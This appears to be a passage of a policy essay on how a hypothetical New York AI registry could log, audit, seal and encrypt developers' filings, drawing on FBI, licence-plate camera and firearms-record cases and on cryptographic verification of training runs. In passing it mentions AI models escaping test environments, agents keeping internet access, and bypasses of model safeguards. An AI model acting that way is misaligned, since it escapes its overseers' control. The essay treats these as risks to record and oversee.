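Some FBI staff call the suspension "FISA jail", and several witnesses feared that colleagues were avoiding searches they ought to run. This is a serious possibility. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that favours renewing Section 702, reports that the government's privacy oversight board learned of threats to life that searches about Americans had helped to stop. However, nobody who ran searches told the inspector general that they were reluctant to do so themselves, and nobody has properly analysed the decline. The number of searches about Americans has since risen by about a third, to 7,413 in the year to November 2025, according to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's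 *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

DIGIT would face the same risk if its staff stopped opening risk summaries to avoid awkward questions. It could approve routine reading of new filings in advance and question staff only about unusual access to records.

The FBI also does not track the requests for sensitive searches that it refuses. A former deputy director said he had turned down several, but without records the FBI could not give the inspector general any examples. A log of refused requests would show what searches officials had wanted to run and whether approvers ever turned any down.

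### The searches that nobody logged

The FBI's main system had a filter that let a user narrow the results of a search to a particular person's messages. Around August 2024 the National Security Division learned of the filter and concluded that each use was a new search under the law. The software had not treated these uses as searches, so it had not required a reason or an approval for them. It had not recorded them either, so nobody can now say how many times staff used the filter to read an American's messages.

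The division thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, because each was narrower than a search that staff had already justified. That is plausible, but an official may have good grounds to search for a foreign spy and none to single out one of the Americans who wrote to him. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and turned it back on after rebuilding it to log each use.

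In March 2026 the surveillance court ruled against search filters that bypassed the required approvals and records, according to press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government had not published the ruling by late October, six weeks after the legal deadline, so outsiders can't tell how far it concerns the filter the FBI said it had fixed.

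Eight days after the ruling, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 percent. That figure may well be correct, but it covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans and that the lawyers had reviewed, so it leaves out unlogged searches. An opinion piece, Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, makes this point and accuses the government of covering up misuse. The point about unlogged searches follows from how the rate is calculated, but the accusation is harder to judge without the ruling.

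Mislabelled searches can also escape the full review. Lawyers reviewed a random sample of 498 searches that FBI staff had labelled as searches for foreigners and found four violations, including two searches for Americans. In another check of 10,667 such searches, they found 64 for Americans. Most of these were mistakes, but in an earlier case one employee had used the wrong label to avoid writing a reason. If a registry reviews only "sensitive" queries, the reviewer should regularly sample the others too.

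The department's lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's system. They work from logs that the FBI sends them each week, and they have sometimes discovered problem features by watching staff use the software. An auditor of an AI registry should have a test account to try every button, including search, filter, print and export, and check that each use is logged.

Reviewers also need staff and a lasting mandate. The FBI's national-security audit unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies, and its parent office lost its independent status during the inspector general's review. The 2024 law required the department to review every search, but that requirement was set to end by April 2026. Section 702 itself lapsed in June 2026, but KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's annual approval expires.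 As with the chemical-plant files, Congress had not required the safeguard to last as long as the data.

### Licence-plate cameras

Outsiders audited another system without waiting for an official reviewer. Flock Safety sells cameras that record number plates, and many American police forces let one another search the records from their cameras. The company's log shows which force made each search, when, how many camera networks it covered, and the reason the officer typed. A small town's log can therefore contain searches by police from across the country.

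In May 2025 the news site 404 Media analysed a search log that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, under a public-records law. It reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". The log recorded which local force ran each search, but not necessarily any federal agent who had asked for it as a favour.

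The same outlet found that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her pregnancy. The reason entered in the search log was "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents that emerged later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus. The logged reason was unusually explicit, but a reader still needed the case file to understand why the deputies were looking for her.

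These discoveries depended on officers recording their real reasons for searching. Flock responded partly with software that blocks certain searches when the reason contains a term such as "abortion" or "immigration". That stops careless officers, but a determined one can type "investigation" instead, which makes the log less useful. Requiring a case number would be better, because a reviewer can look it up.

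An AI registry could not publish its raw log. If Larkmoor saw that DIGIT had opened its file nine times in a week, it would know an inquiry was coming. DIGIT could publish the log after a delay of perhaps a year, with the names of junior staff removed and entries about open cases held back.

### Firearms records

American gun dealers keep records of their sales, and Congress has tried to stop the government from turning them into a national register. A 1986 law, quoted in Senator Chuck Grassley's letter to the auditors, forbids new rules that would establish "any system of registration of firearms". Congress has also barred the firearms bureau, the ATF, from spending money on consolidating or centralising dealers' records. But the ATF needs some of the same information to trace guns found at crime scenes to their first buyers.

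GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) counted 25 firearms-related data systems at the ATF, 16 of which contained dealers' information on buyers, and examined four used in tracing. Two of the four had not always complied with the ban on consolidating dealers' records. One let staff search participating dealers' records electronically, but the ATF had kept data from dealers that had since closed. The other contained data from a regional programme that ran from 2007 to 2009. A third system complied with the ban but broke the ATF's own retention limit, because it still held more than 10,000 buyers' names after the two years allowed.

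An access log would not have revealed this, because keeping the records was itself the violation, even if no one opened them. The auditors had to compare what the systems contained with what the law allowed, much as the IRS inspects agencies that receive tax data. If a registry has a deletion date, someone outside the office should search for expired entries each year, including in backups.

The bureau deleted the closed dealers' records in March 2016, during the audit, according to *ATF not fully compliant deleting FFL records* (2016). The audit seems to have prompted the deletion. The regional programme had ended seven years earlier, so its data was kept long after anyone needed it.

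A clean result can also go out of date. An earlier review, GAO's *Federal Firearms Licensee Data* (1996), examined two of the bureau's systems and found that both complied. It also recommended that the bureau check its other systems, and the bureau's inspectors soon reported that the ones they examined complied too. The regional programme began about ten years later. Neither review used a random sample of systems, so the result for four of them can't be used to estimate how many of the other 12 with buyers' data had problems.

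### Warnings to hospital staff

Even a mild response to an improper query may prevent another. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees at a large academic medical centre whom monitoring software flagged between January and July 2018 for opening the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night and did not email the other 225. According to HealthITSecurity's *Employee Email Warnings Reduce EHR Snooping, Unauthorized PHI Access*, the email said that the system had identified them opening a record without a known work reason.

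Of the 219 employees who received the warning email, 4 (about 2 percent) offended again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who did not receive it. The rate of repeat offences was therefore 95 percent lower among employees who were warned.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Culbertson is the chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which MedPath's entry for the trial, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists as lead sponsor. That entry describes the trial as randomised, but the published paper's title describes it as "nonrandomized". If the hospital chose whom to warn, the two groups may have differed from the start, though only a very large difference would produce 2 percent against 40. The monitoring software also measured the outcome, so an employee who learned to avoid being flagged would count as reformed.

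The software was also recording the unwarned employees the whole time, and 40 percent of them did it again. A log seems to deter few people if nobody tells them that someone is reading it. DIGIT could send such warning emails at almost no cost. They would probably stop an official who was merely curious about Larkmoor, but would do much less to stop one paid by a competitor.

### How many queries to review

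A random sample can easily miss rare misuse. At the FBI's figure of 0.2 percent for searches without enough facts to justify them, a reviewer who checked 300 searches at random would have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.998^300). She would need to check about 1,500 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

These figures assume that she recognises every improper query she sees. If half of them carry a convincing false reason, only 0.1 percent of queries are improper ones she can recognise. A sample of 300 then has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one, and she needs about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. A clean sample also does not rule out a higher rate of misuse. Even if 1 percent of all queries were improper, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 percent of the time.

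Random sampling is especially poor at finding patterns. Suppose an official opens Larkmoor's entry eleven times in a week, in a year with 10,000 queries in total. A random review of 300 queries has about a 28 percent chance of including at least one of the eleven views, and any single view may look routine. The chance of including two or more, which might make the reviewer suspicious, is only about 4 percent. A simple count of views per official and company would find all eleven. A large register needs both methods, since random samples give an unbiased estimate of the error rate and counts identify individual officials with unusual patterns of access.

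A small AI registry can avoid the problem by reviewing every view of its records. If 30 developers each file four risk summaries a year and five officials open each summary once, the log will contain 600 views a year. One reviewer spending five minutes on each view could check them all in 50 hours. The FBI's reviewers checked about fifteen times that many searches in the year to April 2025.

### What a perfect log would still miss

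Reviewing every line of the log does not help if the reasons officials give are false or empty. An official who wants Larkmoor's test results for a friend can cite a real incident and give the correct case number. The reviewer may notice that the official was not working on that case, but only if the office separately records who was.

An official who exports the whole registry may leave only one line in the log, which looks the same as a single view unless the software also records how many entries were exported. A technician who copies the database files directly may leave no line. Bulk exports should therefore require a second person's approval, and the log should record their size.

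When DIGIT forwards a summary to another agency, the reviewer also needs that agency's log and a right to inspect it. The Illinois camera log contained searches by outside police forces only because those forces had to use the shared system. If DIGIT let other agencies read summaries in its own software instead of emailing them, every view would appear in one log, although an official could still photograph the screen.

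An audit can also check only whether a query followed the rules. A lawyer in the New York Attorney General's office could use Larkmoor's summary to open a case about customer records, state her reason truthfully and pass the audit, because the RAISE Act doesn't limit how officials use the filings. The Census Bureau's 1943 list of Japanese Americans, which was lawful at the time, would also have passed. But if DIGIT had to publish how often other agencies used its filings, and for what kinds of case, developers could at least see such uses and ask the legislature to forbid them.

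## Technical ways to collect less and reveal less

An access audit can find misuse only after an official has read a file, and it doesn't flag uses that the law allows. If the registry never held a readable copy of the most sensitive details, officials would have less to misuse. Some tools for this are decades old and already protect ordinary web browsing. Others, particularly those for checking a large training run without seeing it, have worked only on small models or are still only proposals.

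### Filing a hash in place of the record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

Larkmoor could therefore send DIGIT only the hash of its training record. If a judge later authorised an inquiry, Larkmoor would hand over the record, and DIGIT would hash it and compare the result with the hash on file. Cryptographers call the filed hash a commitment, because Larkmoor can't swap in a more flattering record afterwards, and they call handing over the record "opening" the commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of such methods, explains that a developer can also open a commitment at chosen positions,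 so DIGIT could check one week of the run without seeing the rest.

A bare hash does not hide a number that people can guess. Suppose Larkmoor files the hash of its planned compute, 3.0 × 10^26 operations, written to two significant figures. There are only 90 such values between 1.0 × 10^26 and 9.9 × 10^26, so a rival who obtained the hash could hash all 90 on a laptop and see which one matched. Using six significant figures would raise the number of candidates to 900,000, but a laptop computing a million hashes a second could still check them all in under a second.

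To stop a rival from finding the compute figure by guessing, Larkmoor attaches a secret 256-bit random number to it and hashes the two together. The rival would then have to guess the random number as well, and there are about 10^77 possibilities, far too many to try. To open the commitment, Larkmoor reveals both the figure and the random number. It needs a new random number for every filing, because if it reused one, identical hashes would show that the figure had not changed. The law should also treat a lost random number as a failure to file, because otherwise companies could lose the number deliberately to avoid revealing the figure.

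Software for all this is free and standard. But Larkmoor could hash a false figure on the first day. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a ledger of hashed training records, acknowledges that its checks show that the evidence is intact but not that the developer carried out the training correctly.

### Checking the record against the training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that a developer keep a "training transcript", consisting of its data, its settings and intermediate copies of the model, and file only hashes of it. To tie these hashes to what the chips had really done, software built into each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model then in its memory.

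Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explains the hashes they found. They and the developer would then re-run short stretches of the training on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would learn whether the results matched and whether the run had obeyed the rules, without seeing the data or the model.

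The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the run they are meant to catch. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, about the size of Larkmoor's cluster, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reached twice a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. If the limit were the size of the training run for GPT-3, a 2020 model, inspectors would need about 24,300 a year.

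Storing copies of the model would cost very little compared with the training run. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of Larkmoor's model takes up two terabytes, so daily copies over an 87-day run would fill 174 terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training would add several times that. Re-running parts of the training costs more, and Shavit expected developers to accept a total overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent.

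He did not build the system or solve its central problem, which is that a developer knows the true transcript and so may be able to forge a different one that ends in the same model. Other researchers had already fooled the earlier method on which he based his. Filing a hash of the data and settings before training starts would make forgery harder, because the developer would not yet know what the chips would record. But this is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so much of the data does not exist until training is under way.

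Researchers have since built parts of the scheme. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training a model publishes hashes of its intermediate copies. A checker then draws the segments to re-run, using a random number generated after the hashes are published. *OVIG* (2026) also leaves the full copies with the trainer, who reveals only the segments drawn. A registry could easily adopt this order, with DIGIT choosing what to inspect after the filing deadline.

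Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a fuller system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software writes a signed chain of hashes during training and re-runs about 1 percent of the updates. In their main tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The system almost always caught undeclared training data in amounts that other research has found to be enough to corrupt a model.

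Small falsifications are harder to catch. If the system relied only on re-running 1 percent of updates, it would miss a single false update 99 percent of the time, all of 100 false updates 37 percent of the time, and all of 500 less than 1 percent of the time. The largest model tested was also about 500 times smaller than Larkmoor's and was trained on two chips. The same overhead on an 87-day run could add 16 days, which a company racing a competitor would resent.

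The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma designed it mainly so that researchers could trust one another's results, and the assumption seems reasonable for that purpose. It is much weaker when the trainer is a company with billions of dollars at stake and excellent programmers.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that assumption. It lets a developer convince a checker that a computation followed the stated steps without revealing the private data it used. But these proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small part of an existing model, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step takes to run. If the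 same ratio applied to Larkmoor's run, 35 days of computing at full speed would need about 96 years of proving on the same cluster.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, reduce the computation needed by proving less. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks some test passages, and the developer proves how well the model scored on them. For the operations they covered, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The method might eventually let Larkmoor prove some of its test results without handing over the model. It could not confirm the compute figure, because it does not cover how the developer trained the model.

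Proofs of the training itself have another drawback for a company like Larkmoor. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training method, which is often a trade secret.

Trusted hardware runs a program in a sealed part of the chip and signs the result. It is far faster than a proof, but everyone has to trust the chipmaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers it potentially "highly applicable" to treaties. However, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the sealed mode on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips. It also rated proof of training as still needing research and development.

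None of these methods reveals a run that the developer never declared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that its declared jobs add up to everything its data centres could have done. Over 90 days at full speed, Larkmoor's cluster could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations. The declared run used 3 × 10^26, which leaves enough capacity to train another frontier model. But if the cluster ran at 40 percent of full speed, it performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the declared run accounts for nearly all of them. The inspector therefore needs a trustworthy measure of how heavily the chips were used.

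### Keys that several bodies share

Some information has to reach the registry because the company might lose or destroy it. Larkmoor could file it encrypted, with the key split so that no single body holds all of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each of five bodies one point on it. The points at x = 1 to 5 have the values 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so three bodies can work back to the 7. Two points fit many curves. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that two bodies together learn nothing about the key.

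Requiring only three of the five bodies also allows for absences. If each body has an 80 percent chance of answering within an hour, and their absences are unrelated, at least three will answer in that time in 94 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for all five. Both figures would be lower on a holiday weekend.

Which bodies hold parts of the key matters more than the mathematics. If the governor appoints the heads of three of them, the governor can probably open the file. New York might choose DIGIT, a judge, the elected state comptroller, an auditor who reports to the legislature and an outside research institute. In the tax case, when one lawyer was reluctant, a Treasury official found another who was willing. With a shared key, he would have had to persuade three separate institutions, though Congress could still have ordered them all to cooperate.

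Companies already use shared keys to protect their master passwords, and the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names uses them for its backup keys. None of the AI laws in New York, the EU or China requires them for a registry. The nearest proposal in AI policy is more ambitious and would require several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Ansari rates that idea as speculative, with no prototype and no agreed rule for when a signatory does not respond. A registry would need such a rule too, though a delay in opening a file does less harm than an idle cluster.

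A shared key stops protecting an entry once three bodies agree to open it, because an official can then read and copy the file. Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy, so the five bodies should generate their shares jointly, using an existing method in which the whole key never exists on one machine.

### Logs that expose a deleted line

Hashes can also protect the access log from tampering by the people who run it. Suppose DIGIT's software hashes each line of the log together with the hash of the line before it. If a manager deletes a line, the hash stored beside the next line no longer matches. He could recalculate every later hash, so DIGIT has to send the newest one to an outsider each day. The recalculated hash would then differ from the one the outsider already holds.

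A hash tree lets someone check one line of a log without reading the others. The software hashes every line, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains, called the root. A log of 600 views has ten levels at most, so DIGIT could prove to a judge that a line about Larkmoor belongs to the log by showing that line and about ten hashes. Each line must be hashed with its own random number, because names and times are as easy to guess as compute figures.

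The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is a file that a browser uses to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Someone then used the false certificates to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google later designed public logs of certificates, built as hash trees, and major browsers now reject most new certificates that are missing from them. In 2015 Google found from the logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's address that Google had never requested. Symantec said they were for testing.

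Google could catch this because anyone may search the logs for their own name. DIGIT would have to delay or restrict such searches to avoid warning companies about inquiries. It could still give the daily root to the comptroller, a court and every registrant. If DIGIT then showed a judge and a company different versions of the log, they could detect the difference by comparing roots.

The same technique would suit incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets a developer amend a report after learning more. A hash of each version would show whether anyone later altered the original. But a hash chain protects only the entries that the software records, so it would not have exposed the FBI searches that were never logged.

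### What totals reveal

Publishing only totals can still reveal a company's figures, although it seems to avoid the need for cryptography. Larkmoor could work out a rival's incident count from DIGIT's anonymised annual report with the help of a public admission. If only two companies had reported, it would not need the admission. With a total of seven incidents, Larkmoor could subtract its own four to find that its rival reported three, and the rival could work out Larkmoor's count the same way.

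Larkmoor might be unsure whether anyone else had reported. The report covers incidents that DIGIT has reviewed, and according to the New York State Senate, DIGIT may also review reports from members of the public, so some of the seven might not come from a developer. This unintentionally makes it a little harder to tell whether a company reported. But qualifying incidents should be rare, and in many years only one or two companies may have any. If the total were zero, everyone would know that no company had reported an incident that DIGIT reviewed.

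Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem, commonly by withholding a business total if fewer than three companies contributed to it or if one company accounts for most of it. If two of three contributors share their figures with each other, they can still work out the third's, so DIGIT might want a higher minimum. It could also combine several years or publish a range such as "one to ten".

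Adding a random number to the total works well for large counts but badly for small ones. If DIGIT shifted the seven by at most one, Larkmoor would still know that its rival had reported two to four incidents. If DIGIT shifted it by up to six, the published figure could be anything from 1 to 13, and legislators would learn almost nothing about whether incidents were increasing.

Written descriptions can reveal more than numbers. DIGIT may include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", and a single detailed sentence about how a model escaped its test environment might identify the company. The Act's ban on compromising trade secrets or cybersecurity may not cover a rival's incident count. DIGIT could probably set a minimum number of companies by rule, without a new statute.

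### Where records sit and when they disappear

Storing fields separately limits what one thief or one curious official can get. DIGIT could keep contacts in one database and risk summaries in another, linked only by random codes, with a different office holding the list of codes. This needs no new technology, but a careful reader might still recognise a company from its summary.

Sensitive data can also stay with the developer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and send an inspector only hashes of the traffic, which are strings of characters computed from it. The developer would store the traffic itself for as long as the agreement required. An intruder at the inspector's office would find little more than the hashes.

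This lets the company lose the file on purpose. New York's maximum fine for a large developer's first violation is $1 million, and a company facing a lawsuit that could cost far more might pay the fine to avoid producing its test results. The penalty for a missing record should therefore be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst conduct the record could have revealed.

DIGIT could set a separate retention limit for each field, deleting a contact's phone number on the day the company replaces it and an exact compute figure after perhaps three years. It should keep incident reports longer because officials may need to compare them. The software should delete each item on its date unless a named official records a reason to keep it. The chemical-security files stayed online after the law behind them lapsed, partly because no rule required anyone to decide whether to keep them.

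Backups make deletion harder because old copies survive in places that staff have forgotten. Encrypting each entry under its own key solves much of this problem, since destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. If the key is split among five bodies so that any three can rebuild it, three would have to destroy their shares. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that an official exported or DIGIT forwarded in readable form.

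The random value in a commitment also helps with deletion. Once Larkmoor lawfully destroys its record and the random number, the hash left at DIGIT is useless. If the hash had been made from the compute figure alone, the figure could still be found by guessing. Deleting a line from the access log would break the chain, so the log should contain only hashes and code numbers, with the officials' names in a separate file that DIGIT can erase when the retention period ends.

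### What officials still need to read

Sealing has the same weakness as the EU's disclosure on request, because a regulator that hasn't heard of a danger won't ask to see the evidence. This rules out sealing for some fields. The regulator must be able to read incident reports as soon as they arrive, or the 72-hour deadline achieves nothing, and it must be able to read contact details at any hour.

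Sealed entries also hide patterns. If three developers separately discover the same way to bypass their models' safeguards, only someone who can read all three findings will notice. Developers could file a standard code for each type of failure, but new types will not fit the codes, so the form also needs a short description in plain words.

A compute figure could trigger a duty even while it stays hidden, because Larkmoor could attach a proof that the figure exceeds 10^26 without revealing it. Such proofs are quick for a single number, and some cryptocurrencies use them to hide the size of payments. But the proof would not show that Larkmoor had entered the correct figure, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute.

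According to *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), zero-knowledge proofs work well for reporting thresholds but less well for questions that need legal interpretation. For example, a person has to read the account to judge whether a model's deception "materially" raises the risk of catastrophe.

One reasonable division of Larkmoor's information would be:

| Information | Readable at DIGIT | Sealed, or kept by Larkmoor |
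|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Current names and phone numbers, for duty staff | Nothing; DIGIT deletes old ones |
| Compute | Whether the run has passed 10^26 operations, and a broad range | Exact operations, token count and cluster capacity |
| Incident report | Date, reasons, short description, whether internal use was involved | Detailed technical records |
| Risk summary and test results | What the model could do, and whether the danger continues | Working attack methods and results for individual test items |
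| Security measures | A rating | The full description |
| Training data | Amount, as a broad range | Sources |

The risk summary is the hardest to divide. An official needs to know that Larkmoor's agents can still reach the internet, but seldom needs instructions for repeating the escape. In an emergency she might need those instructions too, and might not have an hour to find three keyholders. Hospitals handle a similar problem with "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted record at once and alerts a reviewer. DIGIT could have an emergency key that automatically notifies the other four bodies. This would weaken the seal because a dishonest official could claim an emergency, but the other bodies would know the same day and could demand her reasons.
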